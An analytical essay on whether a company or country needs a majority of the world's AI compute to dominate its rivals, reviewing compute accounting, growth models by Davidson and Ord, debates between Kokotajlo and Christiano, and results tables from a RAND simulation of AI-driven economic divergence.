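# Whether dominance over rivals needs a majority of the world's AI compute

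## What dominance and a share of compute mean

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running AI models. More of it lets a developer build more capable models and run more copies of them, so writers on AI and power ask how much of the world's supply one company or country would need to dominate everyone else. One natural answer is more than half. That answer combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a majority is necessary, which would mean that a company or country with 25 or 33 percent poses no threat of dominance. The second is that a majority is sufficient, which would mean that one with 60 percent is sure to prevail if it tries.

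Published opinions differ on how large a share an actor needs for dominance. The research organisation Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts it at half of world output, for a leader whose rivals trade with one another. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought it would probably be enough if 30 percent of the strategically relevant research took place inside one corporation at the start of a multi-year acceleration in AI, though he gave no calculation for the figure. A reader who commented on the review took half of world GDP as an upper bound, because an actor with that much could probably win by plain military force, and an actor with less might find some other way. Some people expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military means to prevail over all others,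 a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "replacement doctrine".

Forethought counts economic output and Kokotajlo counted research, so none of these figures is a share of compute. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that the two companies would together control most of the world's usable compute by about the end of 2028 if the present trend continues. That doesn't mean either would hold a majority, since two competitors who split 60 percent evenly have 30 percent each. Whether either would be dangerous to the rest therefore depends on whether a quarter or a third of the world's compute is enough for dominance.

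### What the chips do and how to count them

Developers use AI chips to run research experiments, train models, and run the finished models for users, which is called inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

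Two companies with equal shares of compute can have different research capacity, depending on how much they use to serve customers. If one uses half its chips for customers and the other a tenth, and both use the rest for research, the second has 1.8 times the research capacity of the first. The first could close the gap by turning customers away, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

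AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is of little use. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance instead.

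The unit is based on peak specifications, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that actual performance may vary. Two fleets with the same total can differ in memory, in the speed of the links between chips and in how well engineers keep the chips busy. Electrical power is an even worse measure, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Dylan Patel estimates that the newest chips have three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation, so a company with newer chips and a tenth of the world's AI data-centre power may have well over a tenth of the world's AI compute.

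Calculating a share also requires a world total, which could count all chips sold or only those running. Epoch AI estimates that chip sellers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running; if it takes six, about 12 million were. A working fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents would therefore be 10, 12.5 or 17 percent of the world's AI compute, depending on the total used. Because the total is so uncertain and developers rarely disclose their chip holdings, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a developer had 45 or 55 percent.

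### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that, because Google rents much of its hardware to other firms and uses some of the rest to run services such as recommendation systems. Probably no single AI developer used a quarter of the world's AI compute at that time.

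Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. When a customer reaches an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft operates the chips and OpenAI takes part of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total and estimates that including them would add about 25 percent. Dylan Patel, by contrast, counts Amazon's chips as Anthropic's when they serve Anthropic's models. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, restated the forecast as one in which two labs own most of the world's compute, or at least most of it serves demand from them. Serving a lab's demand is much weaker evidence of dominance than ownership. A lab that rents chips decides what runs on them for now, but the owner can decline to renew the lease, and the government of the country where the data centre stands can shut it down.

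A country's share is similarly hard to interpret, because it is normally the sum of what its competing companies hold. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasting scenarios, argues that the compute in a single project matters most, so China could catch up with a much smaller total if it concentrated its chips better. For example, a country with 60 percent of world compute split evenly among six companies has no project larger than that of a rival with 10 percent in one national programme.

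### Three tests of dominance

This kind of dominance is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. In a 2014 definition quoted by Forethought, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as superiority, in technology and in other respects, that is sufficient to enable an actor "to achieve complete world domination". A company that leads its market falls far short of this, as does a country that would win most of its wars. The definition describes an ability, and Kokotajlo points out that an actor who has it might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

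The definition does not specify how an actor becomes dominant. Forethought considers a country that outgrows the others without aggression or breaking any international norm. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine expect a more abrupt route, in which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise its opponents' defences with few resources and little risk. On that second view, a share of compute matters only so far as it determines who builds such AI first.

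In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. The definition does not specify whose resistance the actor must be able to overcome. "Others" might mean the strongest single rival, all rivals combined, or the actor's own government. These are three separate tests, and the debate often fails to distinguish them.

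"More compute than the others" can mean more than any one rival or more than all rivals together. Suppose a leader uses 25 percent of the world's AI compute and fifteen rivals use 5 percent each. The leader has five times the compute of its strongest rival but only a third of the rivals' total. Whether it can dominate them depends on whether they combine, which can't be determined by counting chips.

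Escaping the control of one's own government is a separate test, and it applies mainly to companies. A company could outstrip every competitor and still lose to a court order or a requisition. Forethought thinks it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world, but only if governments do not intervene, and it notes that a government would have strong national-security reasons to do so. Kokotajlo imagined a company using AI to take over the United States government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery, rather than going to war with it. If that can happen, the tests need not be passed in a fixed order. A company with 15 percent of world compute might capture a state whose firms hold 60 percent, and only then be in a position to face the rest of the world.

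A head of government's dominance also depends on people at home. Stead and Hobbs list the people rulers have had to rely on: generals, intelligence services, senior officials, and the soldiers and workers who could refuse to cooperate. AI that did these people's jobs would weaken this check on rulers. Unless that happens, rulers still need their cooperation, and Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could remain internally stable.

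### The required efficiency ratio

The contest between a leader and all its rivals combined lends itself to arithmetic. Let *s* be the leader's share of the world's AI compute, so that the rivals have 1 − *s*. Let each side's output be its compute multiplied by its efficiency, where efficiency is what it gets from each unit of compute through better algorithms, better researchers or better management of the chips. The leader matches its pooled rivals when

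leader's efficiency × *s* = rivals' efficiency × (1 − *s*)

and dividing both sides by *s* and by the rivals' efficiency gives

required efficiency ratio = (1 − *s*) / *s*.

The table shows this for four shares. For comparison, the last column gives the ratio the leader needs against its strongest rival alone, assuming this rival has half of the remaining compute.

| Leader's share | Ratio needed to match all rivals pooled | Ratio needed to match a rival with half the remainder |
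|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 4.5 |
| 25 percent | 3 | 1.5 |
| One third | 2 | 1 |
| 60 percent | 0.67 | 0.33 |

To match its rivals combined, a leader with a quarter of the compute must get three times as much from each unit as they do, while a leader with 60 percent can get a third less. H100-equivalents already account for chip speed, so faster chips count toward the share *s* and should not be counted again as efficiency.

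The ratio is exactly 1 at a 50 percent share, which is the only support in the formula for treating a majority as a threshold. The ratio changes smoothly around that point, from 1.22 at 45 percent to 0.82 at 55 percent, so a modest difference in software would outweigh the difference between a large minority and a small majority. The requirement falls faster at lower shares, from 9 at 10 percent to 4 at 20 percent. Half of world output can become a real dividing line in growth models where a lead compounds, but compounding is an additional assumption that the formula doesn't include.

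Dominating rivals takes more than matching them. At equal efficiency, a leader with 60 percent of the world's AI compute produces 1.5 times as much as everyone else together, which is a comfortable lead but surely not, by itself, the capacity for complete world domination. Suppose that dominance took ten times the rivals' combined output. A leader with share *s* would then need to be 10(1 − *s*)/*s* times as efficient as its rivals, or about 6.7 times with 60 percent of compute and 30 times with 25 percent. The ten is only an illustration, since the true multiple is unknown and presumably differs between a slow economic contest and a surprise attack.

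The formula is only a starting point, because it assumes that rivals pool their chips, that output rises in proportion to compute, and that compute is the only input. The evidence below tests each assumption.

Assuming that all the rivals pool their compute is the case most favorable to them. If only some of them pool, and together they have 40 percent of world compute against a leader's 25 percent, the leader needs a ratio of 1.6 instead of 3. A leading country also has to pool its compute, or the *s* in the formula overstates what any of its projects can use.

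Output could grow more slowly or faster than compute. If it rose only with the square root of compute, a fleet three times as large would produce about 1.7 times as much, and better methods would have to make up a factor of 1.7 instead of the 3 in the simple formula. If large fleets brought economies of scale and output rose with compute to the power of 1.5, the factor would be 5.2.

The formula describes a single moment, but an efficiency advantage must also last. Kokotajlo wrote his review to correct his earlier argument that a project hoarding its discoveries could hold a lead of months or years long enough to use it. If 10 percent of the project's new ideas come from its own work and 90 percent from public research, the public research speeds up its rivals nearly as much as it speeds up the project. The project's lead in time then shrinks, even as its stock of secret ideas grows.

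The assumption that compute is the only input leaves out physical capital, as Forethought's case of the single company shows. Even with a monopoly on frontier AI, and with it nearly all of the world's cognitive labour adjusted for quality, the company would need machines, factories and robots to produce more than half of world output. The essay puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors caught up would have to double its stock every month, to reach $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated a doubling time of about a year once AI can do human work generally, though a later note in the essay treats faster doubling as more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first. At one doubling a year, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months.

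## Growth theory and the case for a 50 percent line

The best-developed case for a majority threshold comes from the mathematics of economic growth. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. He called his conclusions tentative, and applying them to chips requires several further assumptions.

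### How a lead widens

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If all of them grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. A country with eight times Britain's output today would still have eight times Britain's output in a century.

Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to end this stability, at least once AI and robots can do physical as well as cognitive work. Today, a country that gets richer can buy more machines but not more people. With AGI, it could spend output on chips and robots that do people's work. The added labour would produce more output, part of which would pay for more labour. Together with the feedback loops that economies already have, this would make the growth rate rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

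Some recent theory supports his premise under certain conditions, though it doesn't establish who would get ahead. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes unbounded in finite time if the economy accumulates both capital and the data that let machines take over more tasks. Accumulating only one of them gives finite growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies two feedback loops, one in which research in one sector helps research in others and one in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce explosive growth within six years.

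Davidson considers two countries on the same accelerating growth path, one of which starts with 50 percent more output. At 3 percent growth a year, the smaller country needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. It stays 14 years behind, but the relative gap in output widens as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and has over 99 percent of the two countries' joint output. RAND, the American policy research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a similar state, in which feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage until followers can't catch up.

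Davidson illustrates the argument with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y(t) is a country's output at time t, Y0 is its initial output, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. As t approaches 1/(k Y0), the denominator approaches zero and output approaches infinity, which happens sooner for an economy that starts larger.

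Suppose that k is 1, the leader starts with 0.4 of world output, and two rivals start with 0.3 each. None of the three trades with or copies the others.

| Time | Leader's output | Each rival's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 40 percent |
| 1.6 | 1.11 | 0.58 | 49 percent |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 57 percent |
| 2.4 | 10.00 | 1.07 | 82 percent |

The leader never needed a majority to begin with. It only had to be the largest.

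### Why trade among rivals creates the majority requirement

If the two rivals instead trade so freely that they grow as one economy, their starting output is 0.6 and their joint output at t = 1.6 is 15. The leader's output is still 1.11, but that is now only about 7 percent of the total instead of 49 percent. The majority requirement comes from the rivals' trade with one another, because the equation itself has no special threshold at 50 percent.

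Davidson's example is the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, facing a trading bloc with the other 75 percent. He doubts that the United States could bargain its way to a majority. Its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading, so it has little to threaten the bloc with. A natural deal would split the gains from trade so that shares stayed constant. A country with 60 percent could stop trading and still outgrow the rest, so it can hold out for terms that let it keep outgrowing them.

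Treating a trading bloc as a single economy overstates the rivals' strength, since real trading partners duplicate research and keep secrets from one another. Suppose that each of the two rivals gains from the other's output only a fraction *p* of the growth boost it gets from its own. The leader then still wins with 40 percent if *p* is below one third. The threshold therefore lies between the largest share and a majority, depending on how well the others combine. It also depends on whom the leader trades with, since a bloc made up of the leader and one of the two rivals would start with 70 percent.

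### How far growth has to run

Even against fully pooled rivals, a leader with a bare majority must grow a great deal to become dominant. In Davidson's equation, the difference between 1/Y for the leader and 1/Y for its rivals stays constant, so a leader with starting share *s* must multiply its own output by 8(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) to reach 90 percent of the total.

| Leader's starting share of output | Growth needed to reach 90 percent |
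|---|---|
| 50.5 percent | 396-fold |
| 55 percent | 36-fold |
| 60 percent | 16-fold |
| 70 percent | 6-fold |

The top row is a real case. Davidson suggests that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, but his figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5 percent. Without Australia, the smallest of these economies, their share falls below half.

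Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models with a vertical asymptote must stop matching reality before they reach it, although they may describe the early part of a process well. He also shows that the asymptote depends partly on the form of the equation. The usual choice makes the rate of change proportional to a power of the current level, and any power above 1 produces an asymptote. Davidson's equation uses a power of 2. If the rate of change is instead the level times its logarithm, growth is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

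Ord's alternative growth curve is about AI capability, but it can also be used to check Davidson's argument about countries. On Ord's curve, a leader 1.5 times as large as its rival still pulls away. The ratio between them squares at regular intervals, to 2.25, then about 5, then about 26. The lead therefore widens even without Davidson's particular curve, so long as larger economies grow faster.

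Ord adds that an asymptote requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. That is hard to imagine for anything that has to build factories. Davidson's argument doesn't need an asymptote, since a doubling every couple of years is enough to turn a 14-year lead into near-total dominance.

A ceiling on growth would be a bigger problem for Davidson's argument, because the others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson answers that the leader could first seize resources nobody owns, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take 90 percent of the solar system. If countries took resources in proportion to their output, seizing them would make an existing lead permanent but wouldn't create one.

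### Self-sufficiency and the fear of a precedent

No country can make everything that growth requires. Making semiconductors involves steps carried out across the world, and if the United States were cut off from trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would do damage, and imagines that it might cut every country's output to a third of its former level. A country with a majority would still have one, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. Davidson also thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

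But the losses need not be equal. Suppose the leader starts with 60 of the world's 100 units of output and loses two thirds of them, while the rest of the world loses only one third of its 40. The leader then has 20 units against nearly 27, and has lost both its majority and the means of outgrowing the others. Starting from 60 percent, it keeps its majority only if the fraction of output it retains is more than two thirds of the fraction the others retain. That depends on which side holds the inputs that the other can't replace, which a share of total output doesn't show.

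Davidson also considers whether fear of setting a precedent would deter a majority from forming a bloc. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no faction expel another. He thinks this objection could fail in several ways, and he finds two especially convincing. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or the leader might be one country whose government can stop part of it from breaking away.

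The second of these does not help an alliance. By Davidson's figures, the United States has 25 of the allied bloc's 50.5 points, or 49.5 percent. Once the rest of the world had fallen behind, a slight gain would let the United States outgrow its own allies, who have reason to expect this. The alliance would therefore have to rely almost entirely on ideology or some enforceable commitment.

### Diffusion

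Davidson is least sure of the part of his argument that deals with diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. The mere announcement of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, made similar systems much easier to build. A customer can also train a model on another model's outputs, and anyone who obtains a robot can take it apart.

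The leader's own companies would do much of the spreading. AGI would give the United States abundant cognitive labour, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories. If American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms could keep most of the gains. The robots would also be in Germany, as would the next generation of robots they built.

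A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many such sales, even though they would make its own citizens richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power in a coup, or by an American-led bloc that extended today's chip export controls to keep AGI from authoritarian states.

A small change to his equation shows roughly how much diffusion matters. Suppose each side's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction *d* of the other side's. Setting *d* to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 makes both sides always grow at the same rate, so shares never change. A leader that starts with 60 percent must grow 16-fold to reach 90 percent when *d* is 0, but about 680-fold when *d* is 0.5. When *d* is 0.9, it must grow more than a quadrillion-fold, so in practice it never gets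 there. Even these figures understate the leader's difficulty, because the equation leaves out the fact that copying is usually cheaper than discovery.

### Britain and the second Great Divergence

Even if the 50 percent line holds, some country has to reach it. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output, by his account, rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is about a third of the rest of the world's. Multiplying that ratio by eight would give the United States about 73 percent of world output, and the same calculation would take China from a fifth to two thirds.

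This comparison rests on Britain's share of the world economy, which rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900 and went no higher. That rise took four centuries, more than half of which passed before the Industrial Revolution began. While Britain grew, over nine tenths of the world economy remained outside it as a market and a source of materials, whereas a country on its way to 73 percent would have less and less of the world economy left to trade with. Britain also failed to keep its technology to itself, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints despite laws against exporting its early industrial techniques.

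The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence. In the first, a group of industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, which makes it a better precedent for a dominant bloc than for a dominant nation. Anthropic (2025) notes that electrification and the internal combustion engine also accompanied a large divergence in living standards, and warns that AI might likewise concentrate gains in countries that are already rich. Singapore and Canada are among the heaviest users of its Claude models per person, so the early adopters include countries that buy the technology from abroad.

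The studies collected in the White House paper estimate that AI would raise the level of GDP by between about 1 and 45 percent. Even if the United States gained 45 percent and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 33 percent. These studies assume that AI replaces only some human labour, and the paper leaves AGI largely outside its scope. It does cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI replaces human labour completely and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. If the United States alone grew that fast while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. So a second divergence large enough for Davidson's purposes requires that AI do nearly all human work and that rivals go without such AI for years.

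### A head start in place of a majority

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start in AI and the others did not attack it or impose a really effective blockade. He thought a head start of years would certainly be enough, and one of months might be.

His main reason was that technology spreads only as fast as others can copy it. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart that country's products and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Leaks would dwindle too, because once AI systems did the research, few people would know anything worth stealing.

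Davidson answered that the rest of the world would also have AI, either somewhat weaker systems or access to the leader's own, and that this would speed up copying. He conceded that German firms with Chinese AI might well fail to keep up in a very fast software intelligence explosion, where AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips. He estimated that six months could then be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. But such an explosion must eventually run out, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to recover.

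The dispute therefore depends on how fast factories and robots can multiply. A country with 1 percent of world output has to grow 99-fold to match everyone else, which takes more than six and a half doublings. To do that in six months, it must double its output about every four weeks. If it doubled only every three months, it would end up with about 4 percent. Davidson thought it hard to know whether physical capital would double even that fast so soon after a software explosion. Kokotajlo kept the 50 percent line but applied it at a different date, when rivals have comparable AI. He expected the industrial build-up to overlap with the software explosion, so that by then the leader would already have more than half of world output, weighted by its usefulness for further growth.

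Kokotajlo first imagined an Israel that was six months ahead but had 5 percent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew this example as he wrote, because the United States would catch up quickly with that much compute. He replaced it with one in which the United States simply needs six more months, which he called an unlikely setup. A head start measured in months is worth less against a rival with far more chips, because the rival can catch up faster.

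Established companies could also slow the leader down. Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and do business with the second-best AI developer instead, which would give it a strong bargaining position. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it or lure away its suppliers. Davidson replied that the company keeps its secrets on machines without internet access and in its employees' heads, and that starting again from its suppliers would take many months.

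Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to the conclusion itself. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked this, but answered that a country so far ahead would probably find the technology to disable its rivals' nuclear forces at some point. That may be true, but it is a military claim that growth theory can't support.

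### The single company

A single company would face the same race against time. Its $1 trillion of physical capital would have to double every month for nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. The company couldn't buy that much capital in time, because even at $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, the purchases would take 400 years. However, a company can refuse sales that would spread its technology more easily than a country can.

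Davidson first thought monthly doubling unlikely because he was considering the period just after AGI. He later decided that the relevant moment is the end of the software intelligence explosion. The company's AI is better than anyone else's until then, but rivals have roughly equal AI afterwards, so the company must overtake their physical capital by about that time. The later date gives the company more capable AI and more time to experiment with robots than he had first assumed.

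In the discussion that followed, he sketched the version he found most plausible, in which the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number every month at first and then faster. If the capital doubled only once a month, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months. To reach $400 trillion, it would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

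### From output to compute

All of this concerns shares of output. A majority of the world's AI compute gives its holder a majority of output only if compute is the scarce input, which is doubtful. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), once AI can replace human cognitive work, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income approaches 100 percent while that of AI services approaches zero. A country with 60 percent of the chips and 15 percent of the machines and factories might then have a share of output much closer to 15 percent. Shares of compute and output already differ widely. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but the Council of Economic Advisers reports that it hosted about 74 percent of the world's AI compute in May 2025, based on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total.

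Compute must also help its owner get more compute, as output leads to more output in Davidson's model. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for greater chip production. A share of compute helps most directly with software, where progress needs no new chips. Chip production, the loop with the highest odds, depends on factories that the owner of the chips may not control.

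For software, Ord sets out an equation that economists have adapted from growth theory. If C is the compute that a developer devotes to AI research and A is the efficiency of its software, its research labour is C times A, and efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is research productivity, λ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is explosive if λ exceeds β.

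Suppose that two sides share no discoveries and keep their compute fixed. If they start with equally good software, the one with more compute pulls ahead, so a leader facing pooled rivals needs more than half. With better software it can win with less. A leader that uses a share *s* of the compute pulls ahead if its software is more efficient than its rivals' by at least

((1 − *s*)/*s*)^(λ/(λ − β))

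If β is zero, this is the required efficiency ratio, which is 3 for a leader with 25 percent of the compute. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 2 and the same leader needs a ninefold advantage, because it has already found the easier ideas and its rivals haven't. The 50 percent line in this model therefore applies when the leader and its rivals have equally good software, and a leader with less than half the compute needs a larger advantage than dividing its rivals' compute by its own would suggest.

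Rivals must also be able to pool their chips the way countries pool their economies when they trade, but trade doesn't merge their AI research. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued over this years earlier, after *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) claimed that a single project might dominate even if AI progress was gradual. Kokotajlo thought that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than one to trade goods, because it would have to keep its discoveries from the leader. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength. Christiano expected the coalition to look much like the world economy, in which firms sell one another their technology. He thought a project that refused to sell would earn less and fall behind.

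Christiano also doubted that one project could have more compute than all others combined without already accounting for a large part of the world's spending. He said a project that large would be a coalition of states. A project might have more compute than any one competitor but only a small part of the world's. Christiano added that if scale mattered enough for such a project to dominate, its small size would be a gigantic market failure. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant more compute than any one competitor, and that he wasn't sure whether this implied a market failure. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that Christiano did agree that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

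Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company can fund a project for years without profit, as Google did with DeepMind. He came to accept that this gets harder if AI makes the whole economy boom, since backers who can afford the leading project one year may be relatively poor the next. A government could get around the problem by taxing the booming economy to fund a project that kept its discoveries secret. A company might do so by selling the use of its AI without revealing how the AI works.

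Christiano's claim about spending holds only once AI is a large part of the economy. Companies worldwide invested about $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to the White House paper. Half of that was about 0.13 percent of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, and if AI investment were ten times as large, half of it would be about 1.3 percent. While AI spending remains that small, a company or a middle-sized country could buy a majority of the world's AI compute with far less than half of the world's output, and Davidson's argument would not show that it would outgrow anyone.

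## Simulations and scenarios of AI competition

Davidson's argument depends on larger economies growing faster than smaller ones. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), which introduced that term, uses a model without this assumption. It simulates two economies in which AI can do any human work, to find out when the early leader pulls further ahead. Most of the model's parameter values are unknown, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with different values. Other researchers have written scenarios of the same kind of race, with dates and quantities of chips.

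### Four gaps that feed one another

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good the AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does), hardware (how much capacity there is to run it), and other capital, such as machines and buildings. These four gaps determine the gap in income per person.

Better technology makes AI worth deploying more widely, and wider deployment yields data and experience that improve the technology. Both raise income, part of which pays for hardware that allows still wider deployment. The follower narrows the gaps with the leader by copying technology, catching up on adoption and building its own data centres.

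To write this down, let T, D and H be the natural logarithms of the leader's technology, deployment and hardware, each divided by the follower's. A value of 0 means that the two sides are level, 0.5 that the leader is 65 percent ahead, and 4.6 that it is a hundredfold ahead. Let E be the smaller of D and H, because AI does no work without chips to run on. Once the leader's head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

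dT/dt = aT + mE

dD/dt = nT + bD − τ(D − H), where the last term applies only if D is larger than H

dH/dt = rY + cH

Y is the gap in income. The constants a, b and c set how fast each gap grows or shrinks by itself. If a is −0.14, copying closes half of the technology gap in about five years. The parameter m is the strength of learning from deployment, n is the extent to which better technology leads to wider deployment, r is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware, and τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back. Y equals T + E if investment responds quickly to productivity, but the income gap takes longer to open if investment responds slowly.

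### Three ways for a lead to widen

A lead widens if technology improves itself, which in symbols is

a > 0

The leader then gains more from using its better AI to speed up its AI research than the follower gains from copying. Within the ranges Sytsma uses for the other constants, this alone makes the leader pull away.

Learning from deployment can have the same effect even if technology spreads to the follower, so that a and b are both negative. As long as there is enough hardware, the lead widens if

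m × n > a × b

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop between deployment and better technology, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

When hardware is scarce, the lead can still widen if the leader reinvests enough of its income in more of it. The condition is then

m × r > a × (c + r)

Here income pays for hardware, hardware enables deployment, and deployment leads to better technology and more income. A chip shortage may therefore protect the leader, because the richer side can afford to relieve its own shortage first.

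In one of Sytsma's examples, a, b and c are all −0.15, m is 0.2, n is 0.4 and r is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the lead would widen, because m × n (0.08) is greater than a × b (0.0225). But growing deployment soon reaches the hardware limit. The lead then shrinks, because m × r (0.01) is less than a × (c + r) (0.015).

Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but does not prevent it. If the feedback loop between technology and deployment is strong enough, the technology gap keeps growing no matter how slowly the leader builds up its capital.

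### Results of the 4,000 runs

Sytsma drew each parameter at random from a range, with all values equally likely. Some ranges have an empirical basis. The range for how fast followers catch up in deployment is based on the spread of smartphones, and the range for how fast they catch up in hardware is based on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. Reinvestment in hardware runs from 0.3 percent of GDP, roughly what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, to 10 percent, which would be a wartime effort. There is no evidence for the values of m and n, so Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1.

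Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. He paired each head start with both fast and slow investment, which makes eight settings. Each setting has about 500 runs, and each run covers 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, but to less than a hundredfold | Income gap reaches a hundredfold |
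|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 percent | 33.8 percent | 45.8 percent |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 percent | 37.6 percent | 38.8 percent |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 percent | 27.0 percent | 52.8 percent |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 percent | 33.0 percent | 44.8 percent |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 percent | 22.8 percent | 56.6 percent |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 percent | 34.4 percent | 45.6 percent |
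| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 percent | 16.4 percent | 62.0 percent |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 percent | 21.4 percent | 58.4 percent |

The length of the head start barely affects whether the lead shrinks. It appears in none of the three conditions, and the small differences in that column are about what chance would produce in samples of 500. But when the gap widens, a longer head start makes it larger by year 20.

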